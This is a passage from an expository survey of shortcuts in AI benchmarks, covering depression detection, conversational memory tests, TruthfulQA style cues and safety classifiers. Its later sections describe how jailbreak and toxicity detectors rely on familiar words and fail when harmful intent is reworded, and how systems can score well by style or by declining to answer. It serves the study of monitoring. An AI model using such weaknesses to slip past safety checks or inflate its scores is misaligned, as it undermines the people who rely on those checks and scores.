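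The training set had 107 interviews and the evaluation set had 35, 12 of them with depressed participants. The results are reported as F1, which combines the share of people flagged as depressed who are depressed with the share of depressed people who are flagged. Macro F1 averages this score with the equivalent score for participants who are not depressed. A program that labeled nobody as depressed would get a macro F1 of 0.40.

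| Model | Text | Macro F1 | Errors in 35 interviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longformer | participant | 0.72 | 9 |
| Longformer | Ellie | 0.84 | 5 |
| Graph network | participant | 0.85 | 5 |
| Graph network | Ellie | 0.88 | 4 |
| Graph network | both versions must agree | 0.90 | 3 |

The paper doesn't report error counts, but only one count per row fits the published scores for the two groups. By these counts, the interviewer-only graph network got one more interview right than the participant-only one. Combining them got one more right, for a score of 0.90, the highest at the time for a text-only system. More importantly, Ellie's prompts worked about as well as the participant's own words, even though the task is to judge the participant.

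The cue is in the second half of the interview. When Burdisso and colleagues trained the Longformer on only the second half of Ellie's prompts, it scored 0.84, the same as when trained on all of them. Trained on the first half, it scored only 0.60. With the participant's words, it scored 0.73 and 0.67 on the two halves. The words that the interviewer-only graph network associated with depression also clustered in one stretch after the midpoint, where Ellie asks about past mental health problems. In the participant's speech, such words were spread over the whole interview.

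In one interview, Ellie asks whether the participant has ever been diagnosed with depression. The participant has, so Ellie then asks how long ago it was, whether the participant still goes to therapy and why they stopped. The graph network relied on these follow-up questions, which make sense only after a "yes", and not on the first question, which Ellie can ask anybody.

Ellie's side of the transcript therefore contains part of the participant's answer. A past diagnosis is real evidence of depression, but a system that relies on the follow-up questions can't screen for depression, because it needs an interviewer who has already found out about the problem. It would also tend to miss depressed people who were never diagnosed. Removing Ellie's prompts doesn't fully solve this, since a participant-only model can still learn from a sentence such as "I was diagnosed at ten".

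*When Consistency Becomes Bias* (Watawana, Burdisso and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison on two more collections. ANDROIDS contains interviews with 116 Italian speakers assessed by clinicians. E-DAIC extends DAIC-WOZ with interviews conducted by a fully automatic Ellie. The paper also used the official test sets, which the 2024 study did not. Each cell gives macro F1.

| Data | Model | Participant only | Interviewer only |
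|---|---|---|---|
| ANDROIDS | Longformer | 0.79 | 0.98 |
| ANDROIDS | Graph network | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| E-DAIC, development set | Longformer | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| E-DAIC, development set | Graph network | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| E-DAIC, test set | Longformer | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| DAIC-WOZ, development set | Longformer | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| DAIC-WOZ, development set | Graph network | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| DAIC-WOZ, test set | Longformer | 0.68 | 0.53 |
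| DAIC-WOZ, test set | Graph network | 0.59 | 0.62 |

The interviewer's prompts in DAIC-WOZ do contain a cue to depression, but it is less reliable than the 2024 study suggested. The interviewer-only graph network scored 0.88 on the development set but 0.62 on the test set, and the interviewer-only Longformer did clearly worse on the test set than the participant-only one. Watawana and colleagues had chosen each model's settings by its development score, which tends to inflate that score, especially when the set has only 35 interviews.

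On ANDROIDS the effect is much larger and harder to explain. The interviewer-only graph network focused on prompts about family, work and how the person had spent the past week, none of which obviously follows from a diagnosis. The interviewers may have talked differently to patients, but the study doesn't test this. Transcription errors may also contribute. Speech recognition software produced the transcripts for ANDROIDS and E-DAIC, and one E-DAIC transcript wrongly includes "Thanks for watching!" among Ellie's lines. Watawana and colleagues acknowledge that such errors could affect the comparison in either direction.

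### Scrambling the history at test time

The experiments so far mostly compare models trained on different inputs. In *Do Neural Dialog Systems Use the Conversation History Effectively?*, Sankar, Subramanian and colleagues (2019) instead trained models on normal conversations and altered the history only at test time. They tried ten alterations on four datasets, with three small models that write the next reply: an LSTM, an LSTM with attention (which lets it refer back to individual words of the history) and a transformer.

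They measured the change in perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing among at each step. If a model relies on something in the history, destroying it should make the real reply harder to predict and raise the perplexity. These are the results on DailyDialog, a collection of everyday conversations:

| History | LSTM | LSTM with attention | Transformer |
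|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered (perplexity) | 32.90 | 29.65 | 28.73 |
| Last utterance only | +1.70 | +4.76 | +3.28 |
| Last utterance deleted | +5.08 | +4.84 | +2.43 |
| Utterances in reverse order | +4.04 | +3.31 | +1.25 |
| Words shuffled in every utterance | +3.37 | +2.82 | +0.15 |

Shuffling the words barely affected the transformer. On Persona Chat, another set of casual conversations, its perplexity rose from 40.78 to 40.79. Sankar and colleagues suggest that the transformer had learned something like a bag of words, which is also how a TF-IDF baseline represents a text. Shuffling could also have no effect on the LSTM with attention in individual cases. In a conversation about buying a silk coat, it replied "How much is it?" both when the words of the history were in order and when they were shuffled.

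But a small change in perplexity doesn't always mean a model has missed something useful. In casual conversation many replies are possible, and the exact order of the earlier words may not narrow them down much. The transformer was the least sensitive of the three models to most of the changes, yet it had the lowest perplexity on both casual datasets.

The same kinds of model used much more of the history when the task depended on earlier turns. In MutualFriends, two speakers compare information to find a friend they have in common. Removing all but the last utterance raised the transformer's perplexity from 10.63 to 30.74. On bAbI, a set of artificial restaurant-booking dialogues, shuffling the utterances raised the perplexity of the LSTM with attention from 1.06 to over 42. The transformer's perplexity rose only from 1.07 to 1.45, so it still made little use of the order of the utterances.

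Large language models can also reply well without much of the history, at least in the conversations people usually have with them. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) took real conversations and withheld parts of the history, including the model's own earlier replies. GPT-5 graded the new replies and often rated them about as good as those written with the full history. Many follow-up messages contained enough instruction for the model to answer them without the earlier conversation. In math conversations, removing the model's earlier replies sometimes improved the later ones, possibly because a premature answer had misled the model. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) replayed users' messages while changing one of the model's replies at a time, and found that the effect depends heavily on which reply is changed. An average over whole conversations can therefore make the history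 look unimportant even when one earlier reply matters a lot.

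## Keyword search and full transcripts on tests of conversational memory

Designers of memory tests write questions that a system should not be able to answer without the conversation history. Companies and researchers use these tests to compare memory systems, which process past conversations and pass the relevant parts to a language model. Searching the raw log by keyword and giving the model the whole log are much simpler methods that also do well on these tests.

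### What LoCoMo and LongMemEval ask

Maharana, Lee and colleagues (2024) introduced LoCoMo in *Evaluating Very Long-Term Conversational Memory of LLM Agents*. Two language-model agents, each with a persona and a timeline of life events, wrote the conversations, and people then corrected them. Patel and Patel (2025) report in *ENGRAM* that the public version has ten conversations, averaging about 600 turns and 16,000 tokens (words or parts of words) each. Some questions ask for a single fact, such as what a charity race raised awareness for. Others ask for a date, or require common sense or information from several sessions. The "adversarial" questions have no answer in the conversation.

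*LongMemEval* (Wu, Wang et al., 2024) has 500 questions about a user's chats with an assistant. They test whether a system can find details, combine information from different sessions, reason about dates, use the latest version of a fact that has changed, and decline to answer if the user never gave the information. The user typically mentions the relevant fact in passing, for example by asking about insurance for a car bought last month. Wu and colleagues placed these sessions among unrelated ones. The standard version, LongMemEval-S, has about 115,000 tokens of history per question, and LongMemEval-M has about 1.5 million.

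### Memory systems and their two simple rivals

Most purpose-built memory systems reorganize the log before anyone asks a question. Mem0 uses a language model to extract and store facts. HippoRAG 2 and Zep build graphs that link people, things and events, and RAPTOR builds a tree of summaries. MemGPT lets the model move information between outside storage and its context window, which is the text it can process at once. If a summary or a list of facts omits a detail, the model may be unable to recover it later.

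The first rival, BM25, leaves the log as it is. It splits the text into passages and ranks them by the words they share with the question. Rare words count for more, as in TF-IDF, but repeating a word adds less each time, and a match in a long passage counts for less than one in a short passage. Each shared word adds:

idf × f × (k₁ + 1) / (f + k₁ × (1 − b + b × L))

Here idf is the word's rarity weight, f is the number of times the word occurs in the passage, and L is the passage's length divided by the average length. With the common settings k₁ = 1.2 and b = 0.75, one occurrence in a passage of average length adds 1.00 × idf to the passage's score. Ten occurrences in the same passage add only 1.96 × idf, and one occurrence in a passage twice as long adds 0.71 × idf. A language model then reads the top passages and writes the answer, so only the search is a surface method.

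In the second baseline, full context, the developer puts the entire transcript in the context window and asks the question, without any search. This isn't a shortcut in itself, because the model still has to find the answer in the transcript. If it does well, the most likely explanation is that the history is short enough for the model to handle.

### BM25 on six memory tests

In *When Your Agent Opens the Chat App* (August 2026), Li, Zhang and colleagues compared memory systems on six tests, all with GPT-4o-mini as the underlying model. They ran only their own system, REFIND, and took every other figure in their table from *Evaluating Memory in LLM Agents via Incremental Multi-Turn Interactions* (Hu, Wang and McAuley, 2025).

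| System | LongMemEval (%) | Average of six tests (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Mem0 | 36.0 | 25.1 |
| Zep | 38.3 | 26.6 |
| MemGPT | 32.0 | 28.0 |
| Most recent text only | 30.7 | 41.1 |
| Embedding search (text-embed-3-large) | 50.3 | 41.7 |
| BM25 | 45.3 | 48.8 |
| HippoRAG 2 | 50.7 | 53.2 |
| REFIND | 51.3 | 58.2 |

BM25 beat MemGPT by more than 20 points on average and came within five points of HippoRAG 2. But only one of the tests, LongMemEval, consists of dialogue. The others use documents, a novel or a numbered list of facts, which Hu and colleagues split into pieces and gave to each system as messages to memorize. On LongMemEval, BM25 answered 15 fewer of the 300 questions correctly than embedding search, which compares meanings rather than words.

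The setup put some of the memory systems at a disadvantage. To save money, Hu and colleagues gave Mem0 and Zep text in pieces of 4,096 tokens, while BM25 worked with pieces of 512 tokens on five of the six tests. They also found that smaller pieces tend to improve retrieval. They don't list MemGPT among the systems given larger pieces, so piece size doesn't explain its low score.

HippoRAG 2 beat BM25 on five of the six tests, so its graph may well help it find facts. On the full set of tests in Hu and colleagues, which also includes classifying sentences and summarizing novels, the two nearly tied, at 41.6 and 41.5.

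These results suggest that simple retrieval is enough for many of the questions. They don't show that BM25 exploited a flaw, since finding a message by its words is a legitimate way to remember it, and people search their own chats this way. But LongMemEval may make the search unusually easy. Its filler sessions are unrelated to the question, so they should share few of its rarer words, like the random wrong replies in the Ubuntu data. The chat history of a real user who has discussed the same car in thirty conversations would be harder to search.

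The row for the most recent text shows GPT-4o-mini's result without the oldest part of the histories, which average 355,000 tokens in this version of LongMemEval and exceed the model's 128,000-token window. GPT-4.1-mini, which has a million-token window, scored 55.7% with the whole history, compared with 51.0% for MIRIX, a memory system running on the same model.

### Letting an agent search the raw log

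REFIND also uses BM25, but a language model chooses the keywords and can search up to four times. After each search, it reads the matching turns and the turns around them, saves the useful ones as notes and tries new keywords. It can restrict the search to a range of dates, and the program skips sessions it has already returned. A turn moves up the ranking if other turns in its session also match. The model answers from its notes in a separate step.

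REFIND raised BM25's average from 48.8 to 58.2, the highest in the comparison, without any graph or summary. But on LongMemEval, it beat HippoRAG 2 by only about two questions out of 300. Its language model can try a synonym when the first search fails, so REFIND isn't a surface baseline.

Li and colleagues then tested a stronger model, GPT-5-mini, on small samples of LongMemEval-S (50 questions) and LongMemEval-M (15 questions). They took the HippoRAG 2 and full-context scores from another paper.

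| System | S (%) | M (%) |
|---|---|---|
| HippoRAG 2 | 80.0 | 66.7 |
| Full context | 82.0 | 53.3 |
| REFIND, one search only | 84.7 | 68.9 |
| REFIND | 93.2 | 89.3 |

Even a single search did about as well as HippoRAG 2. Replacing BM25 with embedding search lowered REFIND's scores to 91.3% and 82.2%, so matching by meaning gave no advantage here. Each question in the M sample counts for almost seven points, so only the largest gaps there are meaningful. Li and colleagues conclude that much of the benefit credited to elaborate memory structures can be achieved without them. This conclusion is reasonable for questions about specific facts, which make up most of these tests.

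### When the full transcript wins

In *ConvoMem Benchmark*, Salesforce researchers Pakhomov, Nijkamp and Xiong (2025) tested full context on a larger scale. They generated 75,336 questions about simulated business users and compared Mem0 with Google's Gemini 2.5 models given the full context. With fewer than 150 past conversations, full context scored 70–82% even on the hardest questions with evidence in several messages, while Mem0 scored 30–45%.

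That is roughly double, but the gap depends on the type of question. On plain facts about the user, full context started at 94.7% and Mem0 at 77.5%. Mem0 did much worse when it had to combine facts. With 300 past conversations, its accuracy fell from 61% when the answer depended on one message to 25% when it depended on six, while full context stayed at about 83%.

Mem0 also did badly when the relevant message didn't resemble the question. In one example, a user mentions a broken ankle and weeks later asks how to relax over the weekend. A good answer avoids activities that require walking, but a search for "relax" or "weekend" won't find the message about the ankle. A model given the whole transcript at least has that message in its input.

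The result supports the small-task explanation. Pakhomov and colleagues estimate that an hour of chat a day produces only about 100,000 tokens in four weeks, which fits in many current models' context windows. They also kept only questions that models could answer reliably when given the evidence directly. This filter makes it easier to attribute a failure to memory, but it also favors giving the model the full transcript, which always includes the evidence.

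But some questions are hard even when the history is short. *Locomo-Plus* (2026) adds questions that depend on an unstated connection, such as the one between a pet food recommendation and the user's earlier mention of adopting a dog. As the dialogues grew longer, recall of single facts held up, while accuracy on these questions fell sharply.

Full context is also slow and expensive. At 300 conversations, a full-context answer cost about $0.09 and took 23 seconds, while a Mem0 answer cost a small fraction of a cent and took three to seven seconds. Pakhomov and colleagues therefore recommend full context for roughly the first 30 conversations, and retrieval or a mixture of methods beyond about 150. Since Mem0 was the only outside memory system they tested, the accuracy gap may not hold for others.

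### When a memory system wins

Other studies report that memory systems beat full context, but in every row of this table, the developers tested their own system. Patel and Patel are at Rutgers University. The companies Memoket and MemVerge built the systems in *KITE* (2026) and *MemMachine* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026), respectively.

| System | Test | Model | Memory system (%) | Full context (%) |
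|---|---|---|---|---|
| ENGRAM | LoCoMo | GPT-4o-mini | 77.6 | 72.6 |
| KITE | LoCoMo | GPT-4.1-mini | 93.5 | 90.9 |
| MemMachine | LoCoMo | GPT-5-mini | 90.5 | 91.7 |
| KITE | LongMemEval-S | GPT-4.1-mini | 86.0 | 56.8 |

In Wang and colleagues' results on LoCoMo, full context scores close to the memory systems and beats one of them, which contradicts their claim that memory systems outperform it. In Patel and Patel's comparison, full context also beat Mem0 (64.7%), LangMem (55.3%) and Zep (42.3%). LoCoMo's 16,000-token conversations are short for current models, so a good score is weak evidence that a product needs a memory system.

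Small differences in LoCoMo scores mean little. Penfield Labs' *We audited LoCoMo* (2026) found 99 errors in the reference answers to 1,540 questions, which would limit a perfect system to about 93.6%. Some of these answers name the wrong speaker. The language model that usually grades the answers also accepted 63% of answers that were deliberately wrong but on topic. Comparisons between papers are even less reliable. Zep scores 42.3% in ENGRAM's table and 85.4% in KITE's, where the figures for rival systems come from a third paper.

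LongMemEval-S gives better evidence for memory systems. KITE beat full context by 29 points on it, and Patel and Patel report a 15-point lead for ENGRAM. Penfield Labs objects that the history fits in most current models' context windows, so the test measures how well a model handles a long context rather than memory. But the answer can be hard to find even when the history fits. Wu and colleagues found that GPT-4o scored 87.0% when given only the sessions with the evidence and 60.6% when given the full history, so a memory system can raise accuracy by removing the other sessions.

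When KITE's developers ran BM25, a keyword search method, over the memories their system had extracted, it scored 72.4%, 16 points higher than giving the model the full transcript. KITE's own retrieval method added another 14 points. Simple search over the same memories therefore achieved about half of KITE's lead over the full transcript.

### The reward for "no information available"

LoCoMo's adversarial questions contain a shortcut. The conversation doesn't answer them, so a system gets a point for replying "no information available". It should earn this point by checking the conversation and finding no answer, but a system that deletes the conversation can earn it with the same reply.

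Kyrkewood (2026), in *The Sleeping Agent*, tested this with truncation, which keeps the first session and the most recent text, up to 4,000 tokens in total. The table compares truncation with a method that summarizes older text. The first row shows calculated results for a program that deletes everything and always gives the "no information" reply. The adversarial scores for the other two methods follow from their totals.

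| Method | Ordinary questions (%) | Adversarial questions (%) | All questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "no information available" | 0 | 100 | 22.4 |
| Truncation | 17.1 | 77 | 30.5 |
| Summary of older text | 23.8 | 72 | 34.7 |

Truncation's score rises from 17.1% to 30.5% when adversarial questions are included, and these questions supply more than half of its correct answers. Including them also narrows its gap with the summary method, which retains more information. The model's replies to them may be honest, since the text it received lacks the information, but they aren't evidence of memory. The same replies would be wrong if the deleted text had contained the answer.

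The flaw doesn't affect the LoCoMo figures in the previous table, because those studies leave out the adversarial questions. Wang and colleagues call this standard practice. *Memory is Reconstructed, Not Retrieved* (2026) gives two reasons for excluding them: most of the systems it compares don't support such questions, and the questions mainly test whether a system can detect that a question is unanswerable.

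When a benchmark leaves out unanswerable questions, a system loses nothing by inventing an answer whenever it finds none. Maharana and colleagues found that models with long contexts often hallucinate on LoCoMo's adversarial questions, so the usual score, which omits them, may overstate how well models do when given the full transcript. LongMemEval keeps its unanswerable questions, but they make up only 30 of the 500, so a program that always declined to answer would score 6%.

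## Labels and scores that follow the style of an answer

Like LoCoMo's adversarial questions, tests of truthfulness and safety can give points for the wrong reason if their right and wrong answers differ in style. If the true answers in a dataset tend to be cautious denials and the false ones confident claims, a classifier can separate them by words such as "no" and "probably", with no knowledge of the subject. The same can happen in safety data if the harmful messages come from one source and the harmless ones from another, since two sources rarely share a vocabulary.

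Style also affects scores when a benchmark has no fixed labels. Many chat benchmarks ask a person or a language model which of two replies is better, and both kinds of judge tend to prefer longer replies with more formatting. A developer can therefore raise a system's score by changing how it writes.

### Six features of a TruthfulQA answer

TruthfulQA tests whether language models repeat common misconceptions. One question asks what happens if you eat watermelon seeds. The true answer is that they pass through your digestive system, and the false one is that watermelons grow in your stomach. In the original multiple-choice version, a program could find the right option without seeing the question, so in 2025 the benchmark's creators released a version with two options per question.

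Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, checked whether the new version has a similar problem. They trained a logistic regression on six features of each answer:

- whether it opens with a negation, such as "No" or "There is no"
- how many negation words it contains
- how often it uses hedges, such as "probably" or "often"
- its length in words
- the average length of its words
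- the share of its words that are distinct

None of these features depends on the question or on any fact about the world. The dataset has 790 pairs of answers, or 1,580 answers in total. The researchers trained the classifier on four fifths of the pairs, tested it on the rest, and repeated this until every answer had been tested. The classifier labeled 68.9% of the answers correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. Its AUC was 0.715, so a random true answer had about a 72% chance of scoring above a random false one.

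Most of this comes from negation. About 25% of the true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones. An answer that opens this way therefore has a 0.25/(0.25 + 0.06) = 81% chance of being true. But a program that used only this cue would get just (0.25 + 0.94)/2 = 59.5% of the answers right, because most true answers don't open with a negation.

Namjoo and colleagues removed features in turn to see how much each one mattered:

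| Features used | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| All six | 0.689 | 0.715 |
| Without hedges | 0.680 | 0.707 |
| Without the three length and variety features | 0.685 | 0.674 |
| Without the number of negation words | 0.625 | 0.641 |
| Without either negation feature | 0.582 | 0.592 |

Removing only the feature for an opening negation made almost no difference, because the count of negation words already includes the opening word. Three words account for most of the effect. "No" occurs in 195 true answers and 49 false ones, "not" in 96 true and 38 false, and "nothing" in 61 true and no false ones, which makes "nothing" a perfect give-away by the measure that Poliak and colleagues used for inference data.

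A classifier that never sees the question should score 50%, and this one scored 68.9%. That gap of almost 19 points matters more than the comparison Namjoo and colleagues make with one public TruthfulQA leaderboard, where the best score was 66.9% in May 2026. The leaderboard comparison is weak because the top model had only eight billion parameters, the classifier had trained on TruthfulQA answers, and, as the researchers acknowledge, the two scores come from different tasks. They also note that current models come close to human performance on the two-option version, so the classifier does not match a good model.

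### When denial is the right answer

"No" is often the correct response to a misconception. A truthful answer to whether the Great Wall is visible from the Moon, for example, will probably contain a negation. In that case, the pattern comes from the subject of the benchmark, and an honest model should reproduce it. Namjoo and colleagues accept that negation is often appropriate here, but argue that in a general test of truthfulness, an answer's style shouldn't reveal so much about its label.

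Both points seem right, and which matters more depends on what the score is for. A tendency to deny popular myths is part of the ability being tested if we want to know whether a model repeats them. But if we want to know whether the model can tell true statements from false ones, that tendency is a shortcut, because it fails when a surprising claim is true.

To test what happens when the pattern fails, the researchers had a language model write 131 new pairs with the styles reversed. The false answers are longer, open with a negation and contain a hedge, while the true ones are short positive statements. The six-feature classifier got every pair wrong, as expected from how the pairs were made.

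Classifiers that use a language model's internal representations gave more informative results. The researchers trained these on TruthfulQA answers too, then tested whether they could pick the true answer in each new pair. The one built on Llama-3.2-3B was right on 26.7% of the reversed pairs, far below the 50% expected from guessing, but on 63.4% of 131 ordinary factual questions, so it had evidently learned to rely on style. After training on a smaller set, without the pairs that most strengthened the pattern, it got 45.0% of the reversed pairs right. The same change raised the accuracy of a classifier built on SmolLM2-1.7B from 42.7% to 63.4%, but barely affected one built on Qwen2.5-1.5B, which went from 58.8% to 57.3%.

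These results show that TruthfulQA is risky to use as training data. They don't show how much a chat model's ordinary score depends on style, since a model that answers the questions hasn't been trained on these labels. The reversed answers are also rather unnatural. One false answer begins "Nothing cleanses accumulated toxins like fresh juice", which few people would say.

### The same six features on other datasets

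Namjoo and colleagues ran the same test on 13 other datasets. The table shows some of the results.

| Dataset | What the classifier has to separate | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| HaluEval QA | correct and hallucinated answers | 0.973 |
| MedHallu | correct and hallucinated medical answers | 0.821 |
| TruthfulQA | true and false answers | 0.715 |
| MultiNLI | inference labels, from the hypothesis alone | 0.641 |
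| SNLI | inference labels, from the hypothesis alone | 0.591 |
| BoolQ | "yes" and "no" questions, from the question alone | 0.525 |
| PIQA | right and wrong solutions to everyday physical tasks | 0.509 |

HaluEval's hallucinated answers average 11.2 words and its correct ones 2.3. If a question asks who wrote a novel, for example, the correct answer might be just a name, while the hallucinated one is a full sentence. A program could therefore do very well by calling every long answer a hallucination. Removing the length and variety features lowered a classifier's AUC from 0.973 to 0.544.

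This is much harder to defend than the negation in TruthfulQA. Denying a myth is often part of answering truthfully, but a correct answer does not need to be two words long. A detector that learned this rule would flag almost any full sentence as a hallucination. HaluBench has the same problem because it takes 10,000 of its 14,900 test items from HaluEval QA with their original labels. On those items, the six features reach an AUC of 0.971 without using the question or the document that the answer should be consistent with.

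MedHallu pairs a conclusion from a medical paper with a false answer written by a language model. Length alone gives an AUC of 0.710 there, so the other features must contribute a good deal to the 0.821. The two datasets with the highest AUCs both contain false answers from language models, which suggests that using a model to write them doesn't prevent these patterns.

A low AUC does not rule out shortcuts. The six features reach only 0.591 on SNLI, where they miss strong cues that Gururangan and colleagues found, such as the words "animal" and "outdoors". The AUC of 0.509 on PIQA therefore shows only that these six features are almost useless there, and a classifier that uses individual words might do better.

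Accuracy can also make a classifier look better than it is. On OpenBookQA, the classifier's accuracy was 75.0%, higher than on TruthfulQA, but three of every four options in OpenBookQA are wrong, so a program that called every option wrong would be just as accurate. The classifier's AUC was 0.542, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. Namjoo and colleagues rely mainly on AUC for this reason.

### Word counts on toxic messages and jailbreaks

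Safety classifiers sort messages to or from a chatbot into harmful and harmless. Two common tasks are detecting toxic messages and detecting jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to make a model ignore its safety rules. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, trained a logistic regression on TF-IDF values for single words and word pairs. It reached an AUC of about 0.90 on toxicity and 0.98 on jailbreaks.

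They compared the word counts with activation probes, which are small classifiers that take as input the numbers a language model computes internally while it processes a text. A probe on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 0.976 on toxicity and 0.974 on jailbreaks. The word counts did clearly worse on toxicity but about as well on jailbreaks, even though the probe could draw on what the language model had learned.

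To test how much the TF-IDF classifier depended on a few telling words, Lee and Kondor made two altered test sets for each task. In the first, they removed every message that contained any of the classifier's 50 most useful words. In the second, they chose harmful and harmless messages with similar vocabulary. They had transferred the probe in this table from the 7-billion-parameter model to a smaller one without using any labels for the smaller model.

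| Test set | Toxicity, TF-IDF | Toxicity, probe | Jailbreaks, TF-IDF | Jailbreaks, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.904 | 0.951 | 0.982 | 0.934 |
| Without the 50 words | 0.751 | 0.969 | – | – |
| Similar vocabulary | 0.706 | 0.852 | 0.828 | 0.778 |

The jailbreak cells are empty because every jailbreak in the test set contained at least one of the 50 words and was removed. Detecting jailbreaks in that dataset is largely a matter of spotting familiar words.

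The first altered test is a little unfair to the TF-IDF classifier, because Lee and Kondor used its weights to choose the words. The second is fairer. On toxicity, TF-IDF lost 20 points and the probe lost 10. On jailbreaks, both lost about 15, and TF-IDF still scored higher. They conclude that the transferred probe is more robust than word counts, but their results support this for toxicity and not for jailbreaks.

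Familiar vocabulary is a legitimate cue, since a slur is part of what makes a message toxic, and a filter that catches slurs is useful. But a high score doesn't show that a system recognizes harmful intent, because a sender can express the same intent in different words.

The words a classifier learns may also have little to do with harm. Luo and Gowda (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection*, trained a TF-IDF classifier to detect whether a model's reply complied with a harmful request. None of the 50 words and phrases with the highest weights referred to anything harmful. About a third were typical of instructions, such as "here are" and "you should", while words such as "unfortunately" counted toward a refusal. The classifier therefore wrongly flagged some refusals that went on to list helpful resources.

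This evidence is suggestive but thin, because only 16 replies from one of the models and 4 from another had complied. Luo and Gowda also produced the labels with simple rules, one of which looked for harmful or instruction-like content, so the classifier may have learned an instructional style partly because of that rule.

### Harmful and harmless requests on the same topic

Many safety datasets make the task easier by taking harmful and harmless messages from different sources. In *The Entanglement Wall*, Schwarz (2026) trained classifiers on 100 requests from AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests that a model should refuse, and 100 ordinary instructions from Alpaca. Schwarz then tested them on other AdvBench requests and on harmless requests from a third dataset. Two TF-IDF classifiers, one using words and the other short runs of characters, reached AUCs of 0.976 and 0.987.

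He also tested them on 70 pairs of requests. The requests in each pair had the same topic and similar phrasing but opposite labels. For example, a security team may need to analyze a malicious program, while an attacker wants to deploy it. The two requests share most of their technical vocabulary.

| Classifier | Different sources | Same-topic pairs |
|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF, words | 0.976 | 0.535 |
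| TF-IDF, characters | 0.987 | 0.567 |
| Activation probes on five models | 0.996–0.999 | 0.701–0.860 |

The TF-IDF classifiers did little better than guessing on the pairs. The probes did better, but their AUCs also fell a lot, so they must have relied partly on topic. The AUCs understate the practical effect. With thresholds set on the original data, the TF-IDF classifier blocked 46 of the 70 harmless requests, and the probe on Llama 3.1 8B blocked 69. The same probe had blocked none of 250 harmless requests from the third dataset.

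Another of Schwarz's results shows that the wording of such requests contains enough information to separate most of them. When he trained a word-based classifier on some of the pairs and tested it on the others, its AUC was 0.955. Classifiers trained in the same way on activations reached 0.980 to 0.995. The earlier word-based classifier therefore failed because it had learned the wrong words from its training data.

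Some of that information is presumably legitimate, since "analyze" and "deploy" are different requests. But language models wrote the pairs, and they may have given the harmless requests a recognizable style, for instance by mentioning a professional role more often. The AUC of 0.955 is compatible with either explanation. Matching the topics removes one shortcut, but a classifier trained on the new data may learn another.

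### A Polish safety classifier

*Baszta* (Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski, 2026) compares a simple baseline with a neural network on both familiar and new data. The network, also called Baszta, is a Polish BERT-type model that checks messages for hate, vulgarity, sexual content, crime and self-harm. The baseline is a logistic regression on TF-IDF values for words and character sequences. The scores are macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the five categories.

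| System | Familiar data | New data |
|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF with logistic regression | 0.868 | 0.462 |
| Baszta | 0.911 | 0.496 |

On the familiar data, which come from the same sources as the training set, the baseline trails the network by only 4.3 points. The new data are 520 prompts designed to get past safety systems. Most are commands to a chatbot, whereas most of the training messages are statements. The baseline and the network both score about 40 points lower on the new prompts, and the gap between them narrows to 3.4 points.

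The network did not hold up much better than the baseline on the new prompts, at least with thresholds the developers had set on familiar data. It should have if it understood harmful content and the baseline only matched words. With thresholds set on part of the new data, Baszta's macro F1 rose to 0.699. But those prompts include almost no safe messages, and the resulting system flagged every safe message as crime, so this score is weak evidence of how useful the system would be.

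The new data also show that a pooled score can make a useless rule look good. About 97% of the prompts involve crime. On Górski and colleagues' test set, a program that labels every message only as crime gets a micro F1 of 0.910. The neural classifier Baszta scores only slightly higher, at 0.929, and a rival neural classifier scores lower, at 0.903. Macro F1 avoids this problem, but only four of the test prompts are vulgar, so a single error in that category can change the average noticeably.

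### High-stakes conversations

Classifiers based on word counts don't do well on every safety task. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) tests ways to detect conversations in which a model's output could lead to serious harm, such as requests for medical advice. A TF-IDF classifier and several probes were trained on about 8,000 messages written by GPT-4o, then tested on six datasets from other sources, including medical notes and conversations about mental health. The best kind of probe reached an average AUC of about 0.92, and the TF-IDF classifier did clearly worse.

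One reason may be that the stakes of a conversation depend less on particular words. One low-stakes training message uses alarming words to complain that a group of friends can't decide where to have dinner while "everyone starves and waits in agony". A high-stakes message can also be calm and use no alarming words.

Another reason is how the researchers made the data. In their first attempts, GPT-4o relied too much on certain words to signal high or low stakes. They changed the procedure so that GPT-4o wrote about specific situations in a range of styles, then used a word-count classifier to find and remove messages whose stakes were obvious from words such as "minor" or "trivial". The TF-IDF classifier therefore had to learn from data that lacked some of the easiest cues.

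The test data also came from different sources than the training data, a change that hurt TF-IDF in Schwarz's experiment. McKenzie and colleagues don't report how well TF-IDF did on messages from the training source, so it isn't clear how much of its poor performance comes from the change of source rather than the task itself. Either way, the benchmark can distinguish a probe from a word counter, which the jailbreak data above could not. The labels are less certain because GPT-4o assigned them and, although the researchers checked samples by hand, people can reasonably disagree about what counts as high stakes.

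### Length as an advantage in judged chat

When a judge compares two replies, style affects the score directly. In AlpacaEval, a language model judges each system's replies to 805 instructions against those of a fixed baseline model. The score is the win rate, the share of comparisons the system wins. In the second version, both the judge and the baseline are versions of GPT-4.

*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) showed how much length matters by testing the baseline model against itself. Its win rate was 22.9% when it was told to be concise and 64.3% when it was told to be detailed, although its knowledge and abilities were the same. Some instructions deserve a detailed answer, so a small difference would be reasonable, but a gap of more than 40 points is larger than the difference between many models.

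Their correction estimates what the win rate would be if both replies had the same length. For each system, they fit a logistic regression that predicts the judge's preference from three terms:

P(system wins) = σ(q + φ × tanh(D / s) + h)

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns the sum into a probability, and q is the difference in general quality between the system and the baseline. D is the difference in length between the two replies, s is the standard deviation of that difference, and φ measures how strongly length affects the judge. The tanh keeps the length term between −φ and φ, so a reply that is ten times too long gains little more than one that is twice too long. The last term, h, accounts for some instructions being harder for one system than for the other.

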